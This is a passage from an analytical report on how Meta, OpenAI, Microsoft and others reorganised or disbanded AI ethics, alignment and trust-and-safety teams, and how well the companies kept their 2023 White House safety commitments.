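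Meta and its employees could both be right. An average can improve while decisions in some languages get worse, and a test of how accurately AI judges posts is little help in determining whether a wronged user can reach somebody able to help. The employees have seen the failures from inside, but they are few and anonymous, and they have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta designed its own test and has an interest in the result. Error rates by language and type of violation, for both human reviewers and AI, would resolve much of the disagreement.

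Having fewer human moderators can also be good, because the work can traumatize them. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that people object to this trauma, then object again when AI takes over the job. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants to automate. Every job lost that way counts as a safety cut in a tally of layoffs, even if the AI does the work equally well.

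### AI ethics staff at Meta and OpenAI

Meta mostly reorganised its AI ethics staff instead of laying them off. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI product group. It was Meta's second such change in 14 months, after it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. Like Microsoft, Meta could say that the work would continue inside product teams, though ethics specialists may find it harder to delay a launch from there.

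OpenAI created and later closed several teams of this kind, with broader aims than checking products for bias. In May 2024, Hayden Field, still at CNBC, reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. That October, she reported the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work.

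In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity. Chloé Bakalar, an ethicist previously on Meta's Responsible AI team, left OpenAI later that year.

In December 2025, six months after moving to The Verge, Field profiled the societal impacts team that Anthropic, another AI developer, had kept. The team studies how people use the company's models and what effects the models have. Field's later work also covers teams that OpenAI had closed.

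### The White House pledge

In July 2023, two months after the CNBC report, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the White House about AI. Nine more companies signed later. One promise was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". At an AI developer, these teams handle misuse of the company's models, for example by blocking users who try to run scams with them. The pledge set no minimum staffing or budget, and the White House created no system for checking whether companies complied.

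In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. To pass the test on trust and safety, a company had to identify a team for that work and publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

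Only two companies, Google and Inflection, passed this test, compared with an average of between eight and nine per test. They earned the point by including trust and safety assessments in their checks before a model's launch and authorising their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, but failed this test, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

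It is much weaker evidence that the other 14 had powerless teams. A company failed if the researchers found no adequate document, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company with a strong safety team might have failed because it never described the team in public. The wording of the pledge also left a lot to judgement. Across all the tests, the two people scoring each company initially agreed about three-quarters of the time.

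A pass can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company's other behaviour contradicted it. Google passed despite having cut its Jigsaw unit by at least a third in early 2023. Inflection's case is more unusual, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, and a description of a safety team can stay online after its members have left.

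The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, partly so that each company could control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but it rules out some of the best evidence about how they treat these teams, such as the recording of John Montgomery explaining why Microsoft was breaking up its ethics and society team.

### Two academic assessments from 2026

Two papers from 2026 examine AI ethics work more broadly. A review of 161 studies, with several authors from Microsoft, finds that the work has become more professional but that companies support it unevenly. Victor Frimpong argues from a case study of four companies that competition weakens ethics staff even when companies retain them.

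These findings are compatible because better methods and clearer job descriptions can help someone find a problem in a product, but a manager can still ignore the warning when a rival is about to launch. The review's Microsoft authors have an interest in showing that the field has matured, so their less flattering finding about uneven support is more persuasive.

Frimpong's explanation fits Montgomery's remarks at Microsoft. But four cases cannot prove that competition was the cause, since technology companies were also cutting costs and reorganising for other reasons in these years. A stronger test would compare similar ethics teams under different levels of competitive pressure and track how often each changed or delayed a product.
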